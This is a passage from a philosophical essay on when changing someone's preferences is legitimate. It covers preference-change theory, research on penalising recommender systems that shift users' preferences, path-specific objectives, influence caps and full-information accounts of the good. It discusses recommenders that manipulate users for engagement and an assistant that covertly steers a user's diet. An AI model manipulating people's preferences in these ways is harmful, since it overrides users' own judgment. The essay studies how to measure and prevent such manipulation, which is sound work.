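Maya may also have known all along that the birds probably suffered, but only later been moved by it. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) develops a theory of changes like this. Any option has many properties, but only some of them motivate a person at a given time. Her preferences can change when a new property starts to motivate her or an old one stops. Her ranking of combinations of properties, which the paper calls the weighing relation, stays fixed.

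In their example, someone choosing a cake ranks being both sweet and healthy first, being only healthy second, being only sweet third and being neither last. While both properties motivate her, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. If she stops thinking about health and only sweetness motivates her, she prefers the sweet one, although she has learned nothing about either cake.

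An example in Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, is closer to the diet case. Many drivers went off large cars when climate change became a political issue. They had always known that these cars used a lot of fuel, but fuel use had not mattered to their choice. Dietrich and List show that, under certain conditions, the utility of an option x is the sum of its values on the dimensions that motivate the person:

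u(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ), summed over the motivating dimensions j

Suppose Maya always thought the chance of suffering was 80 percent. When only taste motivated her, chicken scored 10 and lentils 6. Now that suffering also motivates her, chicken scores 2. Her estimate hasn't changed, so a judge who looked only at her beliefs would conclude that the article had no effect.

Dietrich and List think that not every such change can be redescribed as learning. Someone who learns in the standard way must already have given some probability to what she discovers, so she can't have been wholly unaware of it. Learning also tends to rule possibilities out for good, while people's preferences often switch back and forth. If Maya eats chicken at a barbecue where nobody mentions farms and refuses it the next morning, the simpler explanation is that what motivates her has changed. People can also plan around these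 changes. A recovering alcoholic, for example, may stay out of a bar because he expects wine to tempt him once he is inside.

The theory can explain how suffering came to matter to Maya at all. But because its weighing relation never changes, it can't easily explain how suffering that already counted as minus 10 came to count as minus 25. Dietrich and List could divide suffering into several properties, such as pain and fear, and say that more of them now motivate her. That might be true, but it would need its own evidence.

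The repaired rule is also unclear about changes in what motivates someone. Maya came to prefer chicken over lentils without any change in her beliefs, which suggests that the rule forbids the change. But Dietrich and List also describe their theory another way, in which a person's fundamental preferences among options as she perceives them are stable, and only her perception changes. On that description, Maya's fundamental preferences stayed the same. They say that choosing between the two descriptions may require psychology. Until that choice is made, a judge can't use the rule to decide about Maya.

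### What the repaired rule allows and forbids

A false belief can change what people choose without changing their fundamental preferences. If someone lies to Maya and says her local farm mistreats its birds, her estimate of the chance that it does may rise to 80 percent, and she will give up chicken while still caring about exactly the same things. The repaired rule therefore has to require better beliefs, not just different ones. The judge then needs to know what counts as better, and one proposal is to compare Maya's new preference with what she would want if she were fully informed.

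Requiring every statement to be true isn't enough, because someone can mislead her with a selection of truths. Suppose a bird she buys has a 30 percent chance of having suffered. A video feed keeps showing her accurate clips from the worst farms, and her estimate rises from 20 to 80 percent, so she goes from 10 points too low to 50 points too high. At 30 percent, chicken would score 7 and she would still prefer it to lentils, so the true clips have led her to a choice against her own priorities. The judge has to assess the overall impression the clips gave her.

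Someone can also influence which of a person's beliefs matter to her while leaving all of them accurate. Dietrich and List mention the political scientist William Riker, who described how a politician can win votes by making a different issue salient. Voters need not believe anything false about the candidates for this to work. But honest campaigners also draw attention to neglected issues, and sometimes those issues deserve it. Dietrich and List suggest that one could compare the properties that motivate a person with the ones that ought to. In some cases this would let the judge distinguish honest campaigners from manipulative ones, but the judge would have to take a view on what ought to matter to people, which the original ban was meant to avoid.

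Vivid information often changes beliefs and fundamental preferences together. Suppose that the footage raises Maya's estimate from 20 to 30 percent and the weight she gives to suffering from 10 to 15. Either change alone would leave chicken with a score of 7, and she would keep eating it. Together they lower the score to 5.5, and she stops. Her new preference needed both changes, so the judge can't attribute it to the new belief alone. The person who showed her the footage also couldn't easily have produced only the permitted change, the one in her belief. A table of mortality figures might have left the weight unchanged, but it might also have given her a poorer idea of what happens on the farms.

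A strict reading of the rule would forbid the footage. It would also forbid telling a woman that her friend died in a motorway crash if the news would put her off driving, even though she could not reasonably complain about being told. A defender of the rule could exempt changes caused by accurate information, but this would also permit picking the most upsetting accurate footage in order to change what a viewer cares about.

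The rule also fails in version C, the case of the covert assistant. Suppose everything the assistant told Maya was true and representative, and her estimate rose to a well-founded 80 percent while suffering still counted as minus 10. Her beliefs improved and her fundamental preferences stayed the same, so the repaired rule allows what the assistant did. She could still complain about the secrecy, because she would have listened differently if she had known.

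## Choosing what to compare the change with

The repaired rule permits what the covert assistant did because Maya's beliefs improved. A judge could instead ignore her beliefs, measure how far the assistant moved her preferences, and object if it moved them too far.

To say that a system changed a person's preferences is to compare the preferences she has now with others that she used to have or might have had. Suppose a woman rates folk music 4 out of 10 when she joins a music app and 7 a year later. Her rating has risen by 3 since she joined. But if her brother joined a folk band that year and she would have reached 7 anyway, the app made no difference. If his practising would instead have put her off folk and left her at 2 without the app, then the app raised her rating by 5.

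### Four baselines

The easiest baseline to use is the person's preferences at the start, because the operator of a system can at least try to record them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use it in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, but call it very crude. People change for many reasons, and using this baseline attributes every change to the system. A system designed only to stay close to it would try to keep people as they were, and the reading app that recommends only crime novels would score very well.

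Another baseline is how preferences would have developed without the system, which is closer to what people usually mean when they say that something changed them. Nobody can observe this for a particular person, so researchers have to estimate it from a control group or a model. The baseline is also vague, because without this app the woman might have listened to the radio or joined a rival app that pushed her much harder. Carroll and colleagues describe an ideal version in which she could see all the content there is, take it in, and fully control how her preferences developed, but they admit that nobody can collect data from such people.

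Their practical substitute is a recommender that picks content at random. It cannot steer viewers, but the content still influences them. If nine in ten programmes in a video library are crime dramas, a random selection will be mostly crime dramas, and a viewer may get used to them.

The remaining option is to compare the system with a reference policy, an agreed rule for what a system should do. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible comparison for educational software. This makes more sense than comparing it with random lessons, but anyone who chooses this comparison has already decided that a tutor's influence is acceptable.

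### From a forecast to a penalty

Carroll and colleagues want a company to predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it. The method starts from records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what those people chose. A list of numbers, uₜ, represents a person's preferences at time t, and another list, xₜ, represents the features of the item she picks. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the item's value to her, xₜ · uₜ, which the researchers call engagement.

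The researchers train a neural network to estimate a person's preferences from her history. They can't check the estimate directly, so they assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices, in which people usually but not always pick what they like best. Then they adjust the network until the choices it predicts match the recorded ones.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it offer a list of items and have the model choose one in the user's place. They add the list and the choice to her history as if both were real, estimate her preferences again, and repeat. Many such runs give a range of preferences she might end up with.

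The next step is to pick some "safe shifts", which are courses of preference that the researchers are willing to trust. They don't claim that these are the only good ones. In the experiments they use the person's initial preferences and the preferences she would develop under random content. The distance from a safe course is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ(new) − xₜ · uₜ(safe)]

where E stands for the average over the ways things might go. Suppose a user picks three items. Under the preferences that the new recommender has given her, they score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, which makes 2.3. Under her baseline preferences, the same items score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which makes 1.5. The distance is 0.8. It is large when a recommender gives someone things that please her as she has become but would not have pleased her otherwise.

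The formula includes only the items she picked, so if she has lost her love of poetry and the app never offers any, the loss doesn't count. Positive and negative differences can also cancel, so an excess of 0.4 on one item and a shortfall of 0.4 on the next add up to zero. And the subtraction assumes that both sets of preferences use the same scale. Carroll and colleagues ensure this in their experiments by giving all preferences the same length, but real people's utilities may not share a scale.

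Finally, the researchers subtract the distances from the engagement that the recommender is trained to maximise. Write r for engagement under the user's current preferences, r₀ for the score of the same items under her initial preferences, and r* for their score under random-content preferences. With penalty weights a and b, the objective becomes

r − a(r − r₀) − b(r − r*) = (1 − a − b)r + a·r₀ + b·r*

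If a and b are both one third, all three scores count equally, as they did in the experiments. The recommender then does best by choosing items that suit the preferences the user has now, those she had before, and those she might have had.

### What happened in the simulation

All the users were simulated, partly because nobody knows real people's true preferences well enough to check the estimates. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, starting around 130 degrees, and the content covered all directions evenly. Users drifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. They chose less randomly near 80 degrees, and even less randomly near 270, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their preferences there.

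Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders that maximised long-run engagement with "myopic" ones that optimised for only the next choice. They trained each kind with and without the penalty.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score under initial preferences | Score under random-content preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
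| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-run recommender got the most engagement by moving users far from where they began and concentrating them in one region. Random content would have moved them towards the opposite region. With the penalty, the recommender kept them much closer to both baselines. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum, so the rise is less impressive than it looks. Engagement fell by about 30 percent, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

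These figures come from recommenders that the researchers trained and scored using the simulated users' true rules. A company would have only its model of its users. When the researchers trained the long-run recommenders inside such a model, it estimated the penalised one's score at 15.15, close to the true score of 15.52. It estimated the unpenalised one's score at 7.17, more than double the true score of 3.36, though it still ranked the two correctly.

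Carroll and colleagues also built the simulation so that a recommender would gain by manipulating people, which may not be true in every setting. They expect real users to change in more complicated ways, for instance because their beliefs about the world change.

### Evidence from real users

No published study seems to have tried the penalty on real people, but researchers have found ways to estimate some of the baselines it needs. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes bots that first watch identical sequences of videos, so that YouTube's system should treat them alike. Some then follow a user's choices while others follow fixed rules, which separates the recommender's effect on viewing from the user's own. Bots have no preferences, though, so this method can't show how a recommender changes them. *A Field Test of Bandit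 Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) describes an experiment in which people rated comics that were shown in a fixed order, selected by an algorithm, or chosen by the participants themselves. A design like this could show how tastes develop with and without a recommender, at least for comics.

In the most informative experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in 2023. The main sample was 4,965 people. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. It also moved them 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction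 on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Party allegiance did not change significantly.

Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and people keep following them and seeing their posts after the algorithm is switched off. People had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

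If the explanation is right, "without the system" could mean that the system is switched off now or that it was never used. A company could switch its algorithm off for some users today, find that their preferences stay the same, and conclude that the algorithm has no influence, even though it had already changed those preferences. Carroll and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed estimating each person's original preferences from her later choices, then simulating her history again from the beginning. Even with simulated users, this worked somewhat less well than forecasting.

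### Taking away the reason to change people

A penalty discourages a system from shifting people's preferences, whatever the cause. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead aim for a system that gains nothing from changing people's preferences, even if it sometimes does so by accident.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and earns the 10. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate every reward as if the person were still standing on the path. On that assumption the short way earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, since it did not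 push him.

For a recommender, the user's preferences take the place of the person on the path. In the example of the music service that wants listeners to settle for cheap background music, a listener might finish a jazz track 60 percent of the time and a background track 40 percent of the time, but a week of background music would raise the figure for background tracks to 90 percent. With one recommendation a week for two weeks, jazz gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 expected plays and background music gets 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so an ordinary recommender picks background music. A path-specific objective values the second week by the listener's original tastes, so background music gets only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and the recommender picks jazz.

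This method also needs a baseline, because someone has to choose which preferences to use in the calculation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using the preferences that would develop under a trustworthy policy, those that a simple rule predicts, or those the person has now. They prefer the first option when designers can simulate the policy's effects.

They tried all three in a simulated feed whose users were assumed to grow more interested in whatever topics they saw. Each version slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive protects people only if the accidental effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who would be radicalised by the content he finds most interesting. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise him would still show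 it to him.

### A cap on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the effect directly, as one of several conditions that an AI system should meet. Their example is a recommender that serves more and more short, exciting content until its users lose interest in anything long. The gap at time t between the system's policy π and a reference policy π₀ is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

where θₜ stands for the person's preferences and d is some measure of distance. The proposal sets two limits:

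Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

Suppose a user's liking for long articles would stay at 60 out of 100 under the reference policy, but falls to 58, 55 and 53 over three weeks with the app. The gaps are 2, 5 and 7, which add up to 14. If the total budget B is 15 and the weekly limit δ is 6, the app stays within the budget but exceeds the weekly limit in the third week.

Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far the person is from the baseline at each moment. An app could take someone from 5 points above the baseline to 5 points below it in a week, a movement of 10, and stay within a limit of 6. An app that moved someone one point a week away from the baseline would break the same limit in week seven. The total is also a little odd, because it counts a lasting shift again every week. A single lasting shift of 2 points would take the total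 past its limit of 15 in week eight.

A more serious problem is that the formula compares averages. If a political feed moves half its users 20 points to the left and the other half 20 points to the right, the average doesn't change, and an operator who calculated one gap for everybody would find no influence.

Kanwal and Tran don't specify the two limits, the measure of distance, or the reference policy, and they say that choosing them involves value judgments. This is candid, but most of the work remains to be done. A regulator couldn't enforce a budget of 15 points, for example, without knowing how a point is defined.

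### When distance is the wrong thing to measure

What would have happened anyway may be bad. Suppose a man's friends are drawing him into online betting, and an assistant answers his questions about the odds so clearly that he loses interest. Compared with what would have happened anyway, the assistant has changed him a great deal. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing course involves addiction or discrimination. That baseline is also a poor guide for people who have stopped wanting things because they could never have them.

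A large change may also be welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022) object in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that baselines can't show this because they leave out higher-order preferences.

Even a small change in preference may be manipulative. If a traveller slightly prefers one hotel to another, a single fake review may be enough to reverse her choice. Her preferences have hardly changed, but she has still been cheated. If she saw through the review, her preferences would not change at all, though she could still reasonably resent it.

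Carroll and colleagues could accept much of this. They say only that shifts outside their safe ones deserve a closer look, not that all of them are wrong, and they expect their method to penalise some harmless recommenders. A measure of distance is useful as a warning, particularly for a company with millions of users, where nobody will examine each case. But a warning based only on the size of a shift will miss the fake review.

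### Measuring Maya

When only Maya's belief changed, her score for chicken fell from 8 to 2 while her score for lentils stayed at 6. Her preference for chicken over lentils therefore went from plus 2 to minus 4, a shift of 6 points. If the same changes happened in all three versions of the diet case, the versions would be alike when measured from her initial preferences.

The course without the system seems to be a better comparison, but the result depends on which other sources Maya happened to have. In version A she was curious about farming, so without the assistant she would probably have found a similar article elsewhere, and the assistant's effect was close to zero. In versions B and C she would probably have gone on eating chicken, so the feed and the covert assistant each moved her by about 6. If the assistant in version A had been her only source, its effect would also have been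 6. If her sister had been about to tell her the same facts in version C, the covert assistant would have made no difference in the end, but Maya could still have complained about it.

Random content is a suitable comparison only in version B, where it would mean a feed that occasionally showed her a poultry clip. It is hard to say what a random answer to her request for an article would be.

A path-specific objective wouldn't have helped her in version B either. It would have given the feed no credit for viewing time that resulted from a change in her tastes. But the clips held her attention even before her tastes changed, so the feed would still have chosen them, and she would have gone off chicken as a side effect. In version C, the objective would have removed any reward for turning her against chicken, but whoever instructed the assistant wanted to turn her against it and would not have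 chosen such an objective.

A cap of 5 points would forbid the full shift in version C, and also in version A if the assistant was her only source. The covert assistant could stay under the cap by being slightly less persuasive. A shift of 4 points would leave chicken at 4 and lentils at 6, and she would still switch.

A judge can get the expected answers for both assistants by choosing a suitable reference policy. Suppose the policy is that an assistant answers questions accurately and never argues for a diet unless the user asks. The assistant in version A followed this policy, so the distance is zero, while in version C it is 6. The judge gets these answers because, in choosing the policy, she has already assumed that answering a request is acceptable and covert persuasion is not. She still needs a reason other than the size of the shift for treating them differently.

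## Asking what the person would want with full information

A judge could also look at which direction a person's preferences moved. On the full-information test, a change is acceptable if it moves her preferences towards what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoning without error. This test handles two of the earlier cases better than a measure of distance does. The man who lost interest in online betting once he understood the odds changed his preferences a lot, but presumably towards what he would want if he knew all about betting. The traveller's preferences hardly changed when she switched hotels because of a fake review, but they moved away from what she would want if fully informed.

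The test is attractive because information often seems to improve what people want. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of wanting to drink from a glass until one learns that it holds poison. Another is wanting to see a man hanged until one learns that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused. The test also keeps some of the original ban's neutrality, since the judge consults only the person's own wants. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, doubts that full information would remove every odd desire, and mentions John Rawls's example of a talented man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. If the man would still want this with full information, the judge can't count the pursuit's pointlessness against whoever got him interested in it.

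Philosophers devised the idea as an account of what is good for a person, which is a different question from whether she has a complaint. For example, the clinic that secretly conditioned its patients to hate cigarettes would probably pass the test, but the patients would still have a complaint. So the test can't settle legitimacy alone, but it could provide good evidence if a judge can find out what the person would want with full information.

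### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The philosopher Richard Brandt wanted to replace talk of what is good with claims that evidence could support or refute. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed asking which of a person's desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The name is misleading because, as Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt kept only the parts of therapy that confront people with facts and logic.

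Suppose a woman has disliked all dogs since one bit her in childhood. Brandt would have her first collect the available facts that bear on her dislike, such as how few dogs bite and how that dog differed from her neighbour's spaniel. She would then repeatedly call these facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at moments when they can affect the dislike, perhaps as the spaniel comes towards her. The repetition matters because Brandt thinks that people learn many likes and dislikes by association and can unlearn them by reminding themselves of the differences between one thing and another. He counts her dislike as irrational if it fades and as rational if it persists however often she does this.

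Brandt doesn't allow anyone to speed things up by calling her fear silly, paying her to stroke the spaniel or relaxing her with a drug. He also excludes the influence of anyone's prestige. According to Sennett, Brandt thought all of these could bring in other people's values, and he wanted only facts and logic to have an effect.

Brandt expects four kinds of desire to fade under full information, including childhood fears. Piper lists the other three in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Some desires rest on false beliefs, as when someone wants to be a stockbroker to please parents who only want her to be happy. Some come from advertising or the surrounding culture, such as a distaste for a low-prestige job that the person might enjoy. Others come from early deprivation, such as a craving for wealth in someone who grew up poor. Piper doubts that this last kind would fade,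 because thinking about a poor childhood might just make a rich woman prouder of her money.

Brandt applied the procedure to desires for things people want for their own sake, which are close to what earlier sections called fundamental preferences. The repaired rule protected those from any change, but Brandt thought facts could properly change them. He worried, though, that if a desire were irrational whenever reminders could conceivably weaken it, then nearly all the desires people have learned would be irrational, including a fondness for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders would actually weaken it. Piper objects that this is no real distinction, because what reminders *would* do is still hypothetical. There does seem to be a practical difference, since a psychologist could try reminding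 someone and see what happens.

Sennett's objection is more serious. A compulsive eater may know exactly what the food is doing to him and still crave it, so Brandt has to call the craving rational. Brandt accepted that some desires learned early and firmly would count as rational for this reason. By this standard, a company could make its customers' cravings rational by making them strong enough. Sennett suggests a third category for desires that information doesn't affect, which are neither rational nor irrational. Someone who accepted this category would at least not have to approve of the company's influence.

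### Railton's better-informed adviser

Full information may give people tastes they don't have now. In an example from James Griffin, quoted by Heathwood, Griffin might love caviar if he had learned to appreciate it, but serving it to him today would do him no favour. Similarly, *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) describes an uneducated labourer who would want to work on difficult theorems if he knew the joy of proving them. That doesn't mean working on a theorem would be good for him as he is.

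Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism* and a second paper of the same year, deals with this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. The test is now what the informed Griffin would want the actual Griffin to want, given the actual Griffin's situation, rather than what he would want for himself. The informed Griffin may love caviar and still see that the actual Griffin wouldn't eat it. On this version of the test, a chef who got the actual Griffin to want caviar he couldn't yet enjoy would be changing his preferences for the worse, but one who slowly trained his palate might be changing them for the better.

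The adviser also has to care about the person he advises, and Railton's definition does not ensure that he does. Heathwood points out that the adviser might despise his ignorant other self and wish him ill. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent makes the account circular, because a benevolent adviser wants what is good for the person, which is what the account was meant to explain. The circularity matters less to a judge who is only assessing an influence. She can use an ordinary notion of goodwill without defining it, although two judges may then disagree about what a benevolent adviser would recommend.

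### Which way of presenting the facts counts

In one of Brandt's examples, a Harvard professor weighing a job offer from Los Angeles should ask himself whether he would prefer the job after cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988) objects, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, that there are many ways to present the same facts, and they can have different effects on what someone wants. The professor might study a table of commuting times or watch a film of the traffic. If he would turn the job down after the film but take it after the table, Brandt needs to say which result counts. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't help much, because a film, a friend's story and a drive on the freeway at rush hour can all be vivid.

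Showing the person all of the films and tables might not settle what he would want, because he would still have to see them in some mixture. Six films and one table might leave him with different wants from six tables and one film.

A better reply draws on Sobel's defence of informed desires in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). Sobel thinks the purpose of the information is to show a person accurately what an option would be like, including how it would feel to live with it. This rules out misleading presentations. If the professor would spend an hour a day in traffic, a film that shows only traffic gives him a false impression of life there, even if the footage is real.

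This test works well when the person is choosing between experiences of her own. It helps less with Maya, who already knew what eating chicken was like. She learned about the bird's life, which either a page of figures or an hour of film could describe accurately. If she would give up chicken after watching the film but not after reading the figures, the test doesn't give a single answer.

### Fitting every life into one head

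Some choices affect what sort of person someone becomes. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, mentions choosing between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. A person will come to value parts of whichever life she picks. To compare the options fairly, her informed self would have to know what each life is like for someone who lives it.

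Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains why this may be impossible. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy enough, because eating one doesn't change the eater's tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is harder, because only a sensitive person can fully appreciate the first and only an insensitive person can fully appreciate the second. To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change character so completely that they might have no settled character left from which to prefer either.

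Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, came to a similar conclusion by considering how an informed self could experience the lives it has to compare. It could live them one after another, but then the earlier lives would affect how the later ones feel. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what another would have been like as a first kiss. Alternatively, the informed self could forget each life before starting the next. Earlier lives would then not affect later ones, but the judgements made in different lives may conflict, and it is unclear which to follow.

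Some philosophers think this demands too much. *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's summary of the debate prompted by a related proposal for an AI system's objective, describes several replies. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, since people accept rough comparisons every day. Anton Tupa argues that a judge can assess a life without adopting its point of view, and doubts that knowing what something feels like adds much to the assessment. Gwern adds that any way of making moral decisions will sometimes go wrong, so an informed self that makes some mistakes is no worse than the alternatives.

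Campbell's reply is the most useful to someone judging a change in preference, who will rarely have to rank all the lives a person could lead. When the differences are large, a rough comparison is enough. A man can know that he would rather not be a gambling addict without having been one. Tupa's reply is less convincing when the choice involves a transformative experience, because what a person can't know beforehand may be what would change her mind.

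### Two facts in two orders

The order in which someone learns things can matter even when there are only two. It wouldn't matter if learning changed only his beliefs and he followed the standard rules of probability. Suppose an investor thinks a shop is as likely to succeed as to fail, so the odds of success are 1 to 1. One report triples those odds and a second, independent report halves them. He ends up with odds of 1.5 to 1 whichever report he reads first, because 1 × 3 × ½ equals 1 × ½ × 3.

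Facts that change what a person cares about needn't work like this. Suppose a nurse is choosing between a job at a hospice and one at a clinic, and scores both at 5. He doesn't yet know what it is like to look after a dying patient, which he will learn by spending a day with one, or that the hospice's night shifts exhaust the staff.

The news about the shifts lowers the hospice's score by 3 no matter when he hears it. The day with the patient raises the score by 4 if he doesn't yet know about the shifts, but by only 2 if he does, because he then keeps his distance from the patient.

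| What he learns first | At the start | After the first fact | After the second fact | Score of the clinic | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | 5 | 9 | 6 | 5 | Hospice |
| The shifts | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Clinic |

In both cases he ends up knowing what a day with a patient is like and how hard the shifts are. A hospice recruiter who introduced him to the patient first could truthfully say that he chose knowing both facts, and so could a clinic recruiter who began with the shifts.

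A defender of the test might answer that the guarded nurse didn't learn what looking after the patient was like, so only the nurse who met the patient first is fully informed. That could be right, but the clinic's recruiter could reply that the guarded day was more realistic, because anyone who takes the job will know about the shifts while doing it. More information about the hospice might not settle which of them is right.

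Sobel's later paper describes a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, in which the tester cleans the taster's palate between flavours and varies the order. The tester can then detect and correct for any effect of order. Nobody can reset the nurse between the two jobs in this way. A researcher could put many similar nurses through the two orders and average the results, but here the average is 5, the same as the clinic's score, and doesn't describe a nurse from either order. It may be better to accept that full information doesn't favour either job. One commenter on Gwern's summary similarly suggests that two lives are incomparable if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one and some the other.

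### Why anyone should listen to the informed self

Rosati argues that even if there were a single informed self with a clear preference, the actual person might not care about it. Norlin illustrates this with a woman who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her informed self would need empathy to understand the effect on them, but the actual woman may lack it. She might then care no more about her informed self's wish that she be kinder than someone who hates chocolate would care about the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-lover.

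Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's present motives include her ideals about what sort of person to be. If the blunt friend wishes she were more considerate, the adviser is telling her how to become what she already wants to be. The reply depends on her having that wish, because without it the adviser is closer to a stranger who is more considerate than she is.

David Enoch has a more basic objection, which Sobel discusses. He argues that people who think wanting a thing makes it good have no reason to prefer informed wants to actual ones, because informed wants would be better only if they tracked something that was already good. He compares this to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading set the time, a flat battery would do no harm.

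Sobel answers that a person who is wrong about an option doesn't, in a sense, want that option. A woman may be desperate to marry her high school sweetheart and not realise that they would make each other miserable. She wants the marriage she imagines. This explains why people need information without assuming that anything is good independently of what they want. The explanation seems right about the marriage, but it justifies only the information she needs to see her options accurately. It gives no reason to put her through every life she could lead. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams, who held a similar view about reasons for action, required only that people be free of false beliefs.

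Shemmer objects that a good adviser would recommend only wants that the person could reasonably adopt when told about them. Suppose someone is about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin. It would be strange for his adviser to hope that he suddenly loses the desire to drink without knowing why. Imagining him with all the adviser's knowledge doesn't help, because he would then be the adviser, and the labourer's problem with theorems would return. So the adviser must be able to justify the change to him, or at least to someone he could reasonably trust. This is easy with petrol because he wants to stay alive. Without such a justification, Shemmer writes, advice "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition".

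Shemmer thinks this version can avoid the problem of fitting every life into one viewpoint, but that it has an awkward result. If someone has eaten only chocolate ice cream, his adviser can't justify a preference for vanilla to him, because the fact that the adviser came to prefer vanilla doesn't give him a reason to prefer it. Yet vanilla might well be good for him. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either this account of well-being or our intuitions about well-being.

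Outside the theory of well-being, the result seems less awkward. People ask locals which restaurants are good, as Sobel points out, and don't find it alienating to discover that they would like something new. Someone who has enjoyed everything his sister recommended has a reason to try her favourite flavour. Shemmer would object that this relies on a wish for pleasure, which a desire-based account of well-being is supposed to explain. Someone judging an influence isn't trying to explain pleasure, so she can accept the sister's recommendation and still require an influencer to be able to justify the change to the person.

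Loeb thinks that philosophers should give up trying to define a person's good by what she would want with full information. One reason is the difficulty of deciding how much information to include. Learning everything relevant could take lifetimes. But if the informed self knows only the science of her own day, then what is good for her depends implausibly on when she lives. This is a problem for a theory of well-being, but not for judging whether a change in preference is legitimate. A doctor in 1900 might have encouraged a taste for something that nobody yet knew to be harmful. The taste was bad for the patient, but the patient couldn't fairly blame the doctor for failing to mention a harm that nobody knew about.

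### Testing a change against particular corrections

A judge can therefore ask for much less than full information. She can check whether a change in preference would persist after specific corrections, such as learning a fact that the influencer left out or hearing the best case for the other side. Both Norlin and Murphy (1999) observe that accounts that require less information may escape Sobel's and Rosati's objections. This weaker test doesn't require anyone to live every life, and the judge can often use it with the actual person.

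The judge first lists what was false or missing in what the person heard, using only facts that the influencer could have known. People who disagree with the influencer should write the opposing case, since the influencer has little reason to write it well. The judge then presents the corrections about as vividly as the original message, because a footnote does little to counter a film. After giving the person time to absorb them, she checks whether the earlier preference has returned. The traveller, for example, prefers the first hotel again once she learns that the review was fake.

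The nurse's case suggests checking whether the order in which people learn facts affects what they want. Corrections normally come last, and a fact learned last may have more or less effect than it would have had earlier. A company with many users could show some of them the correction before the original message and others after it. If the two groups end up wanting different things, the result depends partly on the order, and the company shouldn't describe either group's preference as simply what informed users want.

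The results are also easier to interpret when a change collapses than when it survives. If a change collapses when the person hears an omitted fact, it probably depended on the omission, although a persuasive case for the other side can also talk people out of sound preferences. A change may survive for reasons other than good information. Participants in the social media experiment went on using their phones less for weeks after the payments stopped. A habit of using an app more could persist in the same way, even after the user learned exactly how the app produced it. This is a smaller version of Sennett's problem with the compulsive eater.

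### Correcting Maya

In version A, the article Maya asked for raised her estimate of the chance that a bird suffered from 20 to 80 percent. Chicken's score fell to 2, while lentils stayed at 6. The best case for the other side might come from poultry farmers who tell her that conditions have improved. They would have to bring her estimate below 40 percent before she went back to chicken. If they lowered it only to 60 percent, chicken would score 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, and she would still choose lentils.

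The article may also have left out a nearby butcher whose birds have only a 10 percent chance of having suffered. His chicken would score 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so she would buy it if she heard about him. She would still prefer lentils to ordinary chicken, so the correction would make her preference more precise without undoing the change. It would be odd to call the article illegitimate because it didn't mention every butcher.

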